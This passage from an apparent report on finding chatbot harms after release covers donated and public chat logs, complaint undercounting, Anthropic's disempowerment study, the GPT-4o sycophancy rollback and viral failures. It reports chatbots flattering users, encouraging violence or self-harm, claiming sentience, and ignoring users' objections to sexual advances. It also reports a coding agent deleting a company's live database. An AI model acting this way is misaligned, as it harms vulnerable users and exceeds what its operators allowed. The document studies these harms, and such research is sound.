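The case for a lower threshold for police referral is strong when reviewers have already read the messages. By June 2025, Van Rootselaar had already lost her privacy from OpenAI. Not telling the police protected her from a visit by officers but left everyone else without a warning. OpenAI also had information that her family, school and local police may not have had. A referral doesn't have to lead to an arrest, and officers can combine it with what they already know about a person. It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented this attack.

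The case for a high threshold depends on how rare such attackers are. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million weekly users, 90 of whom are planning a serious attack, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would face about 900,000 false alarms. If they wrongly referred only 1 in 1,000 of these to the police, they would report about 900 innocent people, ten times the number of real attackers. Some would be novelists, and others would be people describing violent thoughts they did not intend to act on. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop disclosing violent thoughts, and the company will no longer get those warnings.

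The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show where the referral threshold should be, because the public knows about this account only as a result of the shooting. Judging the old rule requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without a referral and how many of those users later hurt someone. The decision looks very poor if there were five such accounts, but if there were 50,000, reviewers would have had much more trouble telling hers apart from the rest.

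Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total averages more than two referrals a day, but it doesn't show whether the number had risen, how many cases reviewers had considered or how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be far more useful if they included what happened after each referral, though perhaps only the police know that.

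In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has yet imposed a duty to warn on an AI company. A ruling for the province could push developers to read more conversations and report more users. If the duty depended on what their staff had seen, it could also give them a reason to look less closely.

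According to the Canadian Press story *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the province's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, and whether those replies could have influenced the shooter's behavior. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for details of the conversations. It opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September it ordered the company to produce the details. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order.

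## Public and donated conversations as evidence for outside researchers

Researchers outside the AI companies can't search a developer's logs, but they can get conversations in other ways. Some offer a free chatbot and record what people type, as in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Others collect chats that users have made public through a link, as in *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026).

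A third method is data donation, in which users give researchers their conversation histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* draws on donations from four countries. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied histories from people who said a chatbot had harmed them.

| Collection | Size | Period | Consent | Likely skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
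| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses | April 2023 to April 2024 | A data agreement, then a second confirmation | Technology workers, Reddit users, people who want anonymity |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations from about 210,000 addresses | April to August 2023 | The website's terms of use | AI hobbyists and researchers |
| Links collected by Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 conversations | Collected in August 2025 | None for research | Chats that people thought fit to share |
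| Four-country donations | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people | December 2022 to February 2026 | Explicit, with payment | Online gig workers; young men in India and Pakistan |
| Logs collected by Moore and colleagues | 391,562 messages from 19 people | Survey open September 2025 to January 2026 | Voluntary sharing by users or relatives | People who reported harm |

### Free chatbots that record their users

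WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, and did not need an account. Visitors to the LMSYS site could talk to any of 25 models or compare two at once. About half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's free, anonymous access may have attracted people who had lower incomes, lived where ChatGPT was banned, or wanted to push the model's limits. About a quarter of its users were in Russia or China. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this access may also have encouraged people to bring sensitive or forbidden tasks.

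How conversations are collected has a large effect on how much harmful content researchers find. Zhao and colleagues ran the same OpenAI classifier on several collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, where people typed anonymously, and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In ShareGPT, an older collection of chats that users had chosen to share, it flagged 0.16%, so the rate in WildChat was nearly 40 times as high.

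Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both large public collections and compared the results with Claude's traffic. A large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more tests of what models could or would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Claude's largest category was web and mobile app development. Neither public collection is a good guide to ordinary use, though Claude's users aren't typical of all chatbot users either.

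Researchers can filter out some of the unusual material. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how AI conversations go wrong, sampled 100,000 English chats after removing those labeled adversarial or explicit. This probably brought the sample closer to everyday use, but it would also have removed evidence of any unexpected harm that arose during sexual role-play.

Harms that develop slowly are hard to find in these collections. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations went beyond ten exchanges, and the original release ended before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024. That cutoff excludes the period of OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025. Even after some filtering, the larger version had only about 1.4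 conversations per IP address, so researchers can rarely follow one person over time.

### Private details in shared links

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation. Security researchers discovered that search engines had indexed many of these pages, so strangers could find chats that users may have meant for one friend. Outsiders could discover this harm after release because the evidence was on the open web. After a public backlash, the companies began removing the links from search results.

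Mollaeefar and colleagues gathered such links from search engines and web archives. They used a model to look for private information in the users' messages and found some in 8.1% of the conversations. Locations made up 39% of the problems, and personal details such as names another 25%. The team's scoring system rated about three-quarters of the problems low-risk, but it rated 2,231 high or critical. The critical ones included passwords and health records that identified someone.

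The 8.1% is probably too low. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations. The model had flagged 83 of these, and the experts agreed on 69. Among the 117 that it had not flagged, they found private details in 31. If these error rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be

0.081 × 69/83 + 0.919 × 31/117 ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

The team deliberately included both chats with problems and chats without them, so the 200 conversations may not be typical. But people tend to share chats they consider harmless, and Mollaeefar and colleagues expect unshared chats to contain even more private information.

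Among conversations longer than about 15,000 characters, 20% contained private details, and 60% of those disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. Users may become more trusting as a chat goes on, or the last steps of a task may require more specific information, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Health advice in donated conversations

Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, published in October 2026. They recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. Participants downloaded their full history with OpenAI's export feature, and a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses before they uploaded the file. Participants also gave their age and gender.

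The histories contained 15,555 health conversations from 754 people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards in the reply. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply and counted as high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

By this measure, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions but 8% to 12% for general health information. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. In another, it gave a pregnant user specific medication doses without suggesting she consult anyone.

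Gemini then rated 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. For example, the rating for a recommendation of heavy exercise fell from 6 to 1 because the user had once had surgery on the small intestine. A test that uses isolated prompts would miss such failures. But the study does not establish that ChatGPT had access to the earlier chats when it replied, and a judge that has read a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to rate a reply as high-risk.

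The researchers also compared the models used in the conversations, based on the ratings made without a profile. In every country, the high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

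The rates for GPT-5.2 are lower than those for GPT-5.1 but still above those for GPT-3.5. They are based on only 30 to 282 conversations per country. The donations ended in February 2026, so the study does not cover later models.

Differences between the models' users could explain only part of the rise. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk rate was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. But these people may have asked harder questions later.

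The scoring method could also explain some of the rise, because a longer conversation has more chances of a high-risk rating. If each reply had a 3% chance of that rating, 14% of conversations with five replies would count as high-risk, and 26% of those with ten. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations as a possible cause and claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

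One of the two researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. This supports Gemini's warnings but doesn't show how many dangerous replies it missed. The study also has no information on whether anyone followed the advice or became ill.

### Nineteen people who reported psychological harm

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, began with people who said they had been harmed. They collected chat logs through a survey, which they advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth, and obtained more through the Human Line Project, a support group. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. This left 19 people, with an average of about 20,600 messages each. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats.

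After reading the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for features of a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fit, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least a 9.

The researchers checked Gemini's labels on 560 messages against those of three human raters. Gemini agreed with the majority of the raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. The kappa among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.61. For one code, a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, Gemini's kappa was 0.08.

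Because some codes were so sensitive, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. These counts exclude messages that Gemini missed.

Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, but more than 70% according to a chart caption. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user just said. A more worrying form, attributing grand significance to users or their ideas, appeared in 37.5% of chatbot messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

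When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. (Encouragement is given as 17% in one passage, possibly because the two figures were mixed up.) One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

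These percentages don't measure how common such conversations are among chatbot users. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the team kept only logs with evidence of delusions. The 19 could be a large or tiny share of all such cases. One person in repeated crises could also account for many of the violent messages.

The study can't establish cause either, because it has no logs from similar heavy users who came to no harm. For example, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked longer and invited affection. The team also had no medical diagnoses, so it could not tell who was already ill.

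The logs are still strong evidence that these conversations took place, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events described in them. The logs also show how a case can develop. One participant started out writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A developer could turn that sequence into a test.

### What outsiders can establish without company data

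Outside researchers can show that a chatbot behaves in a certain way, find behaviors that nobody had listed, and publish methods that others can check. With full donated histories, they can also follow people's conversations over years. Donation needs only a working export feature from the developer. However, donors can delete embarrassing chats before they export the rest.

Rare harms are much harder to study with donated conversations. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, we would expect about one such person among the 1,252 donors, and we would need about 27,000 donors to expect 19 such people. Researchers can find enough cases by recruiting people who report harm, but they then don't know how many users those cases came from.

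Developers have data on both the harmful cases and total usage. Moore and colleagues call on them to share anonymized records of harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They want these records to include borderline cases, in which usage looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Those cases would provide some of the comparison missing from the 19 logs, but estimating how common the harms are would also require a random sample of ordinary users.

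### The ethics of reusing shared chats

Someone who uses a link to share a conversation with a friend has not agreed to take part in research, and may not realize that strangers can find the conversation. But developers have used shared chats for other purposes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes training the Vicuna models on conversations from ShareGPT.

Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge that their study used chats whose owners may not have understood how exposed they were. They replaced recognizable identifiers with codes, ran the analysis on their own computers, and read only the 200 conversations needed for the accuracy check. They also withheld details of how they found the links and promised to delete the data after publication. These precautions protect users but prevent anyone from repeating the study.

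Using exposed chats is easiest to justify when the research is about the exposure itself, as it was here, because asking only willing participants would miss the people who didn't know their chats were exposed. It is much harder to justify for training a model or studying chatbot use in general, since researchers can get conversations with consent for those purposes.

Users' consent doesn't remove every privacy risk, however. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but their chats may describe friends or relatives who did not. Automated redaction also misses many private details. Researchers can add to the risk by linking chats. For example, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing, linked conversations when the same person seemed to be using several internet addresses.

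WildChat's creators have removed some users' data on request. To support such removals, the story-writing study requires others to retrieve the conversations from the official WildChat release, so its own data don't preserve text that a user has withdrawn. But removing data from the release doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether researchers have a legal right to chatbot data

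The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. This right applies only to services the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

ChatGPT is probably large enough for the Act to cover, but it may not be the right type of service. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, which doesn't describe a private chat. A chatbot that searches the web fits the definition of a search engine more easily. The Act may also cover an assistant built into a platform that the Commission has already designated. Even if the Act covers a service, the company can ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

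The Act therefore gives researchers no general right to chatbot logs. A companion app with five million users in the EU would be too small for designation, however intimate its conversations were. Its users could still request their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and donate it to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that another team has collected ChatGPT histories this way.

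## Complaints, ratings and the harms users do not notice

A user who believes a chatbot has harmed them can press a thumbs-down button, write to the company, review the app, complain to a regulator or join a support group. All of these depend on the user knowing that something went wrong, but many users don't, and some give the conversation a thumbs-up.

### Where complaints go

Rating buttons produce the most user feedback. When a Claude user presses one, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, which let Sharma and colleagues sample more than 500,000 rated conversations from about a year. But users can give a thumbs-down for either a wrong date or a dangerous dose, so the rating alone doesn't show how serious the problem was.

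Outsiders can't see the requests that users send to a company's support staff. The TechCrunch story *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm* reports that some people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted only about 200 complaints against major AI companies in an FTC database that guides law enforcement investigations. They concerned deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on complaints about ChatGPT obtained through a public records request, some of which concerned mental illness. WIRED found at least seven people who had told the FTC that ChatGPT caused them severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises. By comparison, Bergson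 and colleagues found 28 patients at a single medical center whose notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse.

App-store reviews are public, so anyone can count them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800.

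In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot continued its sexual behavior, often after they had objected. Some had repeatedly downvoted its messages without effect. Others had chosen a "brother" or "friend" setting and received advances anyway. In 93 reviews, users described a sexual or romantic approach followed by an offer of a paid subscription. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. The true number of complaints is probably higher than 800, because the team checked few of the reviews that GPT-3.5 did not flag. The team had also dropped the longest reviews, which had the most room for detail, to save money.

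Users had complained of harassment since the app's release in 2017, but these complaints peaked at only 2.97% of a month's reviews, in December 2022, when Replika extended its erotic selfies to male avatars. Complaints fell sharply after pressure from the press and Italy's data protection agency led the company to restrict sexual features. This fall is weaker evidence of cause than the recovery of the drug patient's blood after he stopped taking the pills, because the publicity may also have changed who used and reviewed the app.

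Support groups hear from fewer people but learn much more about each one. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in March 2025, while his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital. The uncle had come to believe that an AI companion could love him. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the group runs an online chat server and four video meetings a week, and vets newcomers because defenders of AI disrupted early sessions.

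Michigan Public (2026) put the group's membership at about 200 in January, including relatives and friends of those affected, and The Hustle later put it at about 400. Brisson told AFP, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, that most members had used ChatGPT but that cases involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently increased. Since ChatGPT is also the most widely used chatbot, its share of the membership doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the others. The group also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, which may attract people with a possible legal claim.

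### How 10,000 people harmed can become 45 reports

Complaints undercount harm because a person has to get through three steps before filing one:

reports = people harmed × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the product × chance of reporting.

Each chance applies only to the people who reached that step. Suppose a chatbot harms 10,000 people. If 30% notice the harm, that is 3,000 people. If 30% of those blame the chatbot, 900 remain, and if 5% of those report it, the company or regulator receives 45 reports. For every report, about 221 other people were harmed and did not report it.

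The middle step can fail even when the harm is obvious. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation, describes Jim, a sign-maker in the west of England who talked to Grok for hours at a time in early 2025. He stopped sleeping and thought he was having a fatal brain hemorrhage. His family took him to doctors and several emergency departments, which sent him home. The family also encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected the chatbot but could not make himself understood. At a psychiatric facility, the staff let him keep his devices, and he went on messaging Grok.

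No one treating Jim made the connection for months. He learned of others' similar experiences only when a news story about Brisson appeared on his new phone. Embarrassment stops other people from reporting. One man told Futurism that he had felt "super isolated" before he talked to Brisson.

Estimating the number of people harmed from the number of reports is unreliable, because nobody knows the three chances. If each were half as large as in the example, 45 reports would mean 80,000 people harmed, and if each were twice as large, 45 reports would mean 1,250.

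Complaint counts are also a poor way to rank harms. A second harm, such as unwanted sexual messages, might affect only 1,000 people. If 90% of them notice it, everyone who notices blames the app, and 5% of those people report it, the app again receives 45 reports, although a tenth as many people were affected. Ranking by complaints therefore gives too much weight to harms that are sudden, unpleasant and clearly caused by the product.

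Publicity can raise the number of reports even if the product doesn't change. If news stories doubled the chance of blaming the chatbot to 60% and tripled the chance of reporting to 15%, the same 10,000 people would file 270 reports. The Human Line Project could have grown because more people became ill, because more people heard of the group, or both. The formula also leaves out mistaken reports. Someone whose psychosis would have begun anyway may blame the chatbot they were using at the time, and press attention would increase these reports too.

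### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues looked in Claude conversations for three risks that they call "disempowerment": reality distortion (false beliefs), value judgment distortion (moral judgments that aren't the user's own) and action distortion (actions that conflict with the user's values).

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out those in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. For example, the potential for reality distortion counted as severe if a user feared a rare disease because of common symptoms and Claude confirmed it without caveats.

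These ratings measure the potential for distortion, because a chat seldom shows what the user later believed or did. For conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. For example, a user might describe confronting a supposed conspirator, or regret sending a message Claude had written. The severe rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

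| Type | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | About 7,200 conversations | 0.048% of all conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | About 7,900 conversations | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | About 13,200 conversations | 0.018% of all conversations |

The last column works out to about 720 conversations for reality distortion, or one in ten of those with moderate or severe potential. For action distortion it is about 270, or one in 50. Sharma and colleagues think the real rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The measured rates could also be too high, because Claude had only the user's account and could not check, for example, whether a colleague was really plotting against them.

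Severity is also hard to grade. In tests, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean confusing moderate with severe. The differences between topics are too large for such errors to explain. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with under 1% for software development.

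Users often asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and accepted the answers with little resistance. In the separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any type received more thumbs-up than average. A developer that relied on ratings to find problems would therefore have had less reason to examine these conversations than ordinary ones.

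Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words, with signs of actual action or value judgment distortion. (The rated sample contained signs of actual value judgment distortion, although the random one did not.) The comparison is partly circular, because expressions of regret were among the signs Claude looked for, and people who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings. This limits its use as evidence that people change their minds once they live with the results.

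Reality distortion was the exception. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations above average, and most of them continued to express those beliefs. Users may have almost no chance of noticing this harm while they hold the beliefs.

Among conversations that users rated, the rate of risky ones rose most sharply around June 2025. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase built up over several months instead of jumping at the release. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. The mix of users giving feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal troubles.

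Better models could produce such a rise on their own. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a new model makes fewer errors and halves those complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.7% although there are still only 20 disempowering conversations.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

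OpenAI had already run into trouble after training GPT-4o partly on its users' approval. OpenAI said the flattering update to the model combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

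OpenAI then judged the model in an A/B test before launch, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test whether or not it was good for them.

The standard test sets also gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. The only warning sign was that some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' apparent approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

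User feedback helped expose the problem within two days of the full rollout. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each chat, as a stopgap, and then withdrew the update. Feedback worked quickly because the change was sudden and users remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If the flattery had increased a little each month, they would have had no such comparison.

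OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account published on May 2, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests and to treating problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would value hands-on testing more and might let volunteers try some models early. Neither account specifies how serious a tester's doubts must be to stop a release.

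When OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o, users who had become attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model for good in February 2026. Pulitzer Center also reports tests by the doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls in which GPT-4o consistently validated a simulated user's delusions. The protests were good evidence of how much people wanted the model, but not of whether it was safe.

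### Harms that one person cannot see

Some harms are invisible to individual users because they consist of differences between replies to different people. For example, Emily and Lakisha, who have identical résumés, might each ask a chatbot what salary to request and be told $82,000 and $80,000 respectively. Both answers are polite and plausible, so neither woman has any reason to complain, and there will be no reports however many people the chatbot treats this way.

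Even if the two women compared their answers, they would learn little, because a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If the suggested salaries have a standard deviation of about $15,000, a tester would need roughly 880 replies for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $2,000. A developer or an outside researcher can easily send that many matched prompts, changing only the name, but they first have to suspect the difference and choose the right detail to change.

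Similar problems arise when a chatbot helps people write. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the views people expressed in their text. They also cite two 2024 studies in which AI assistance made people's work more alike. Each writer may be happy with their own essay, and only someone who reads many essays together can see the loss of variety.

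### Asking users later, and comparing groups

A better complaint form raises only the last number in the formula, the chance of reporting. Doubling it would produce 90 reports instead of 45 in the earlier example, but still none from the 9,100 people who did not notice the harm or did not blame the chatbot.

A follow-up survey can reach some of those people, because the company or researcher decides whom to ask. People can answer questions about sleep, debts and time spent with friends even if they never blamed a chatbot for a problem. Whoever runs the survey would still need to compare their answers with those of similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all, and those in the worst condition may not reply. Surveys are also an inefficient way to find rare harms. By OpenAI's weekly estimate, a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about seven with possible signs of psychosis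 or mania.

Delayed ratings can capture how advice turned out, which immediate ratings miss. Someone who liked a breakup message on the day Claude wrote it could rate it again a month later. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, and that developers train models on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Their experiment with a preference model, which scores replies for use in training, supports the second idea. When the model picked the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of disempowering replies changed little. But delayed ratings would do little for people who still hold a false belief a month later, since they would probably still approve of the reply.

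Controlled trials can detect harms that nobody notices, because researchers measure the difference between groups. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of real interpersonal conflicts, in which talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the relationship. Few users would think to report that as a harm. They also cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. At least for common effects, trials can thus settle the question of blame that Jim's family and doctors couldn't answer.

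Detecting rare effects takes far more participants. If a chatbot doubled the share of people who show signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A total of 981 people completed the trial by OpenAI and MIT.

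## Social media posts as a warning channel

A company can more easily overlook a private complaint than a post that millions of people have seen. Social media can reveal a harm when a single post spreads until a company reacts, or when researchers collect many posts and look for patterns across them.

### Glue on pizza and a deleted database

On May 14, 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. About a week later, according to Quartz, users began sharing screenshots of strange and sometimes dangerous answers. One answer suggested adding nontoxic glue to pizza sauce, and another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* attributed the glue suggestion to an 11-year-old Reddit comment and the rock recommendation to The Onion, a satirical publication.

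Google had tested AI Overviews with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. But according to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious web pages discuss the question, and a geological software company had republished satire about it on its site, so the system presented the satire as a real answer. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts. The screenshots had exposed a general weakness that could also have affected serious searches.

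The posts also changed what people typed. Fortune (2024) quotes an answer about "eating the right rocks" that a reporter got by asking, and Google noticed new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. When people reproduce a failure this way, they confirm that it is real, but the number of screenshots then mostly reflects how many people went looking for it.

Some screenshots were fakes. Google said that alarming answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Even news stories about Google's response repeated some of these claims. Quartz described a viral answer telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews after telling users to eat rocks* listed the pregnancy answer among the feature's errors. Google advised people to check screenshots by running the searches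 themselves. But a search run after a fix can't show what the system answered before it, and outsiders don't have Google's logs.

Google also reported that fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. This figure covers harmful or obscene content, not every false answer, so it is not an error rate. It also counts each question once, no matter how many people ask it.

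A more recent case involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. On April 25, 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, wrote on X that the coding agent Cursor had deleted his company's live database in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the post went viral and that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Two days after the post, the OECD's incident monitor had an entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), that described significant data loss. The first version of a viral story is often the most alarming, and by April 30, Crane said the data had been restored.

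A similar accident had already happened on Replit, another coding service, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive announced new safeguards on X, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Those safeguards didn't protect Crane, who used a different product. A viral post can get one company to fix its product, but every developer has a reason to test for the problem once it is a recognized category of harm.

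### What spreads and what doesn't

The rock answer is funny, obviously wrong, and short enough to fit in one screenshot. Before Google fixed it, anyone could also try to reproduce it. People share such failures for fun, and Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* collects examples from a Reddit forum devoted to them. Few people would want to reproduce Crane's accident, but it was a single dramatic event that did obvious harm.

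Harms that develop slowly are hard to show in a screenshot. One screenshot from the long chats that Moore and colleagues studied might show only a friendly chatbot. Shame also keeps people quiet, since someone who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot would have to reveal them to complain. Statistical harms are even harder to post about, because people like Emily and Lakisha each see only their own salary advice.

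A company that relies on viral posts to learn about harms will tend to fix its most embarrassing failures first, whether or not they do the most damage.

### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

Collecting ordinary posts can reveal problems that never go viral. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried this with Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The team, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a cheap Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at every stage:

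1. The model scanned a sample of posts from May and June 2026, and the team picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms.
2. The team collected 5.7 million posts from those forums, leaving out comments and very short posts. The model kept about 575,000 that described a harm from AI or serious distress about it.
3. The model summarized each of these posts and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks", for a total of 1.6 million.
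4. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained.
5. It took the 20,000 concepts that covered the most posts and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
6. It read the posts again and assigned each to every category that fit.

The computing cost about $3,500. As with Clio, nobody fixed the groups in advance, but the method still favors common problems. The 23,000 least common concepts never reached step 5, so the method could miss a new harm that only a few people had described. The largest category, user frustration, contained 45% of the posts, many of them routine complaints about usability.

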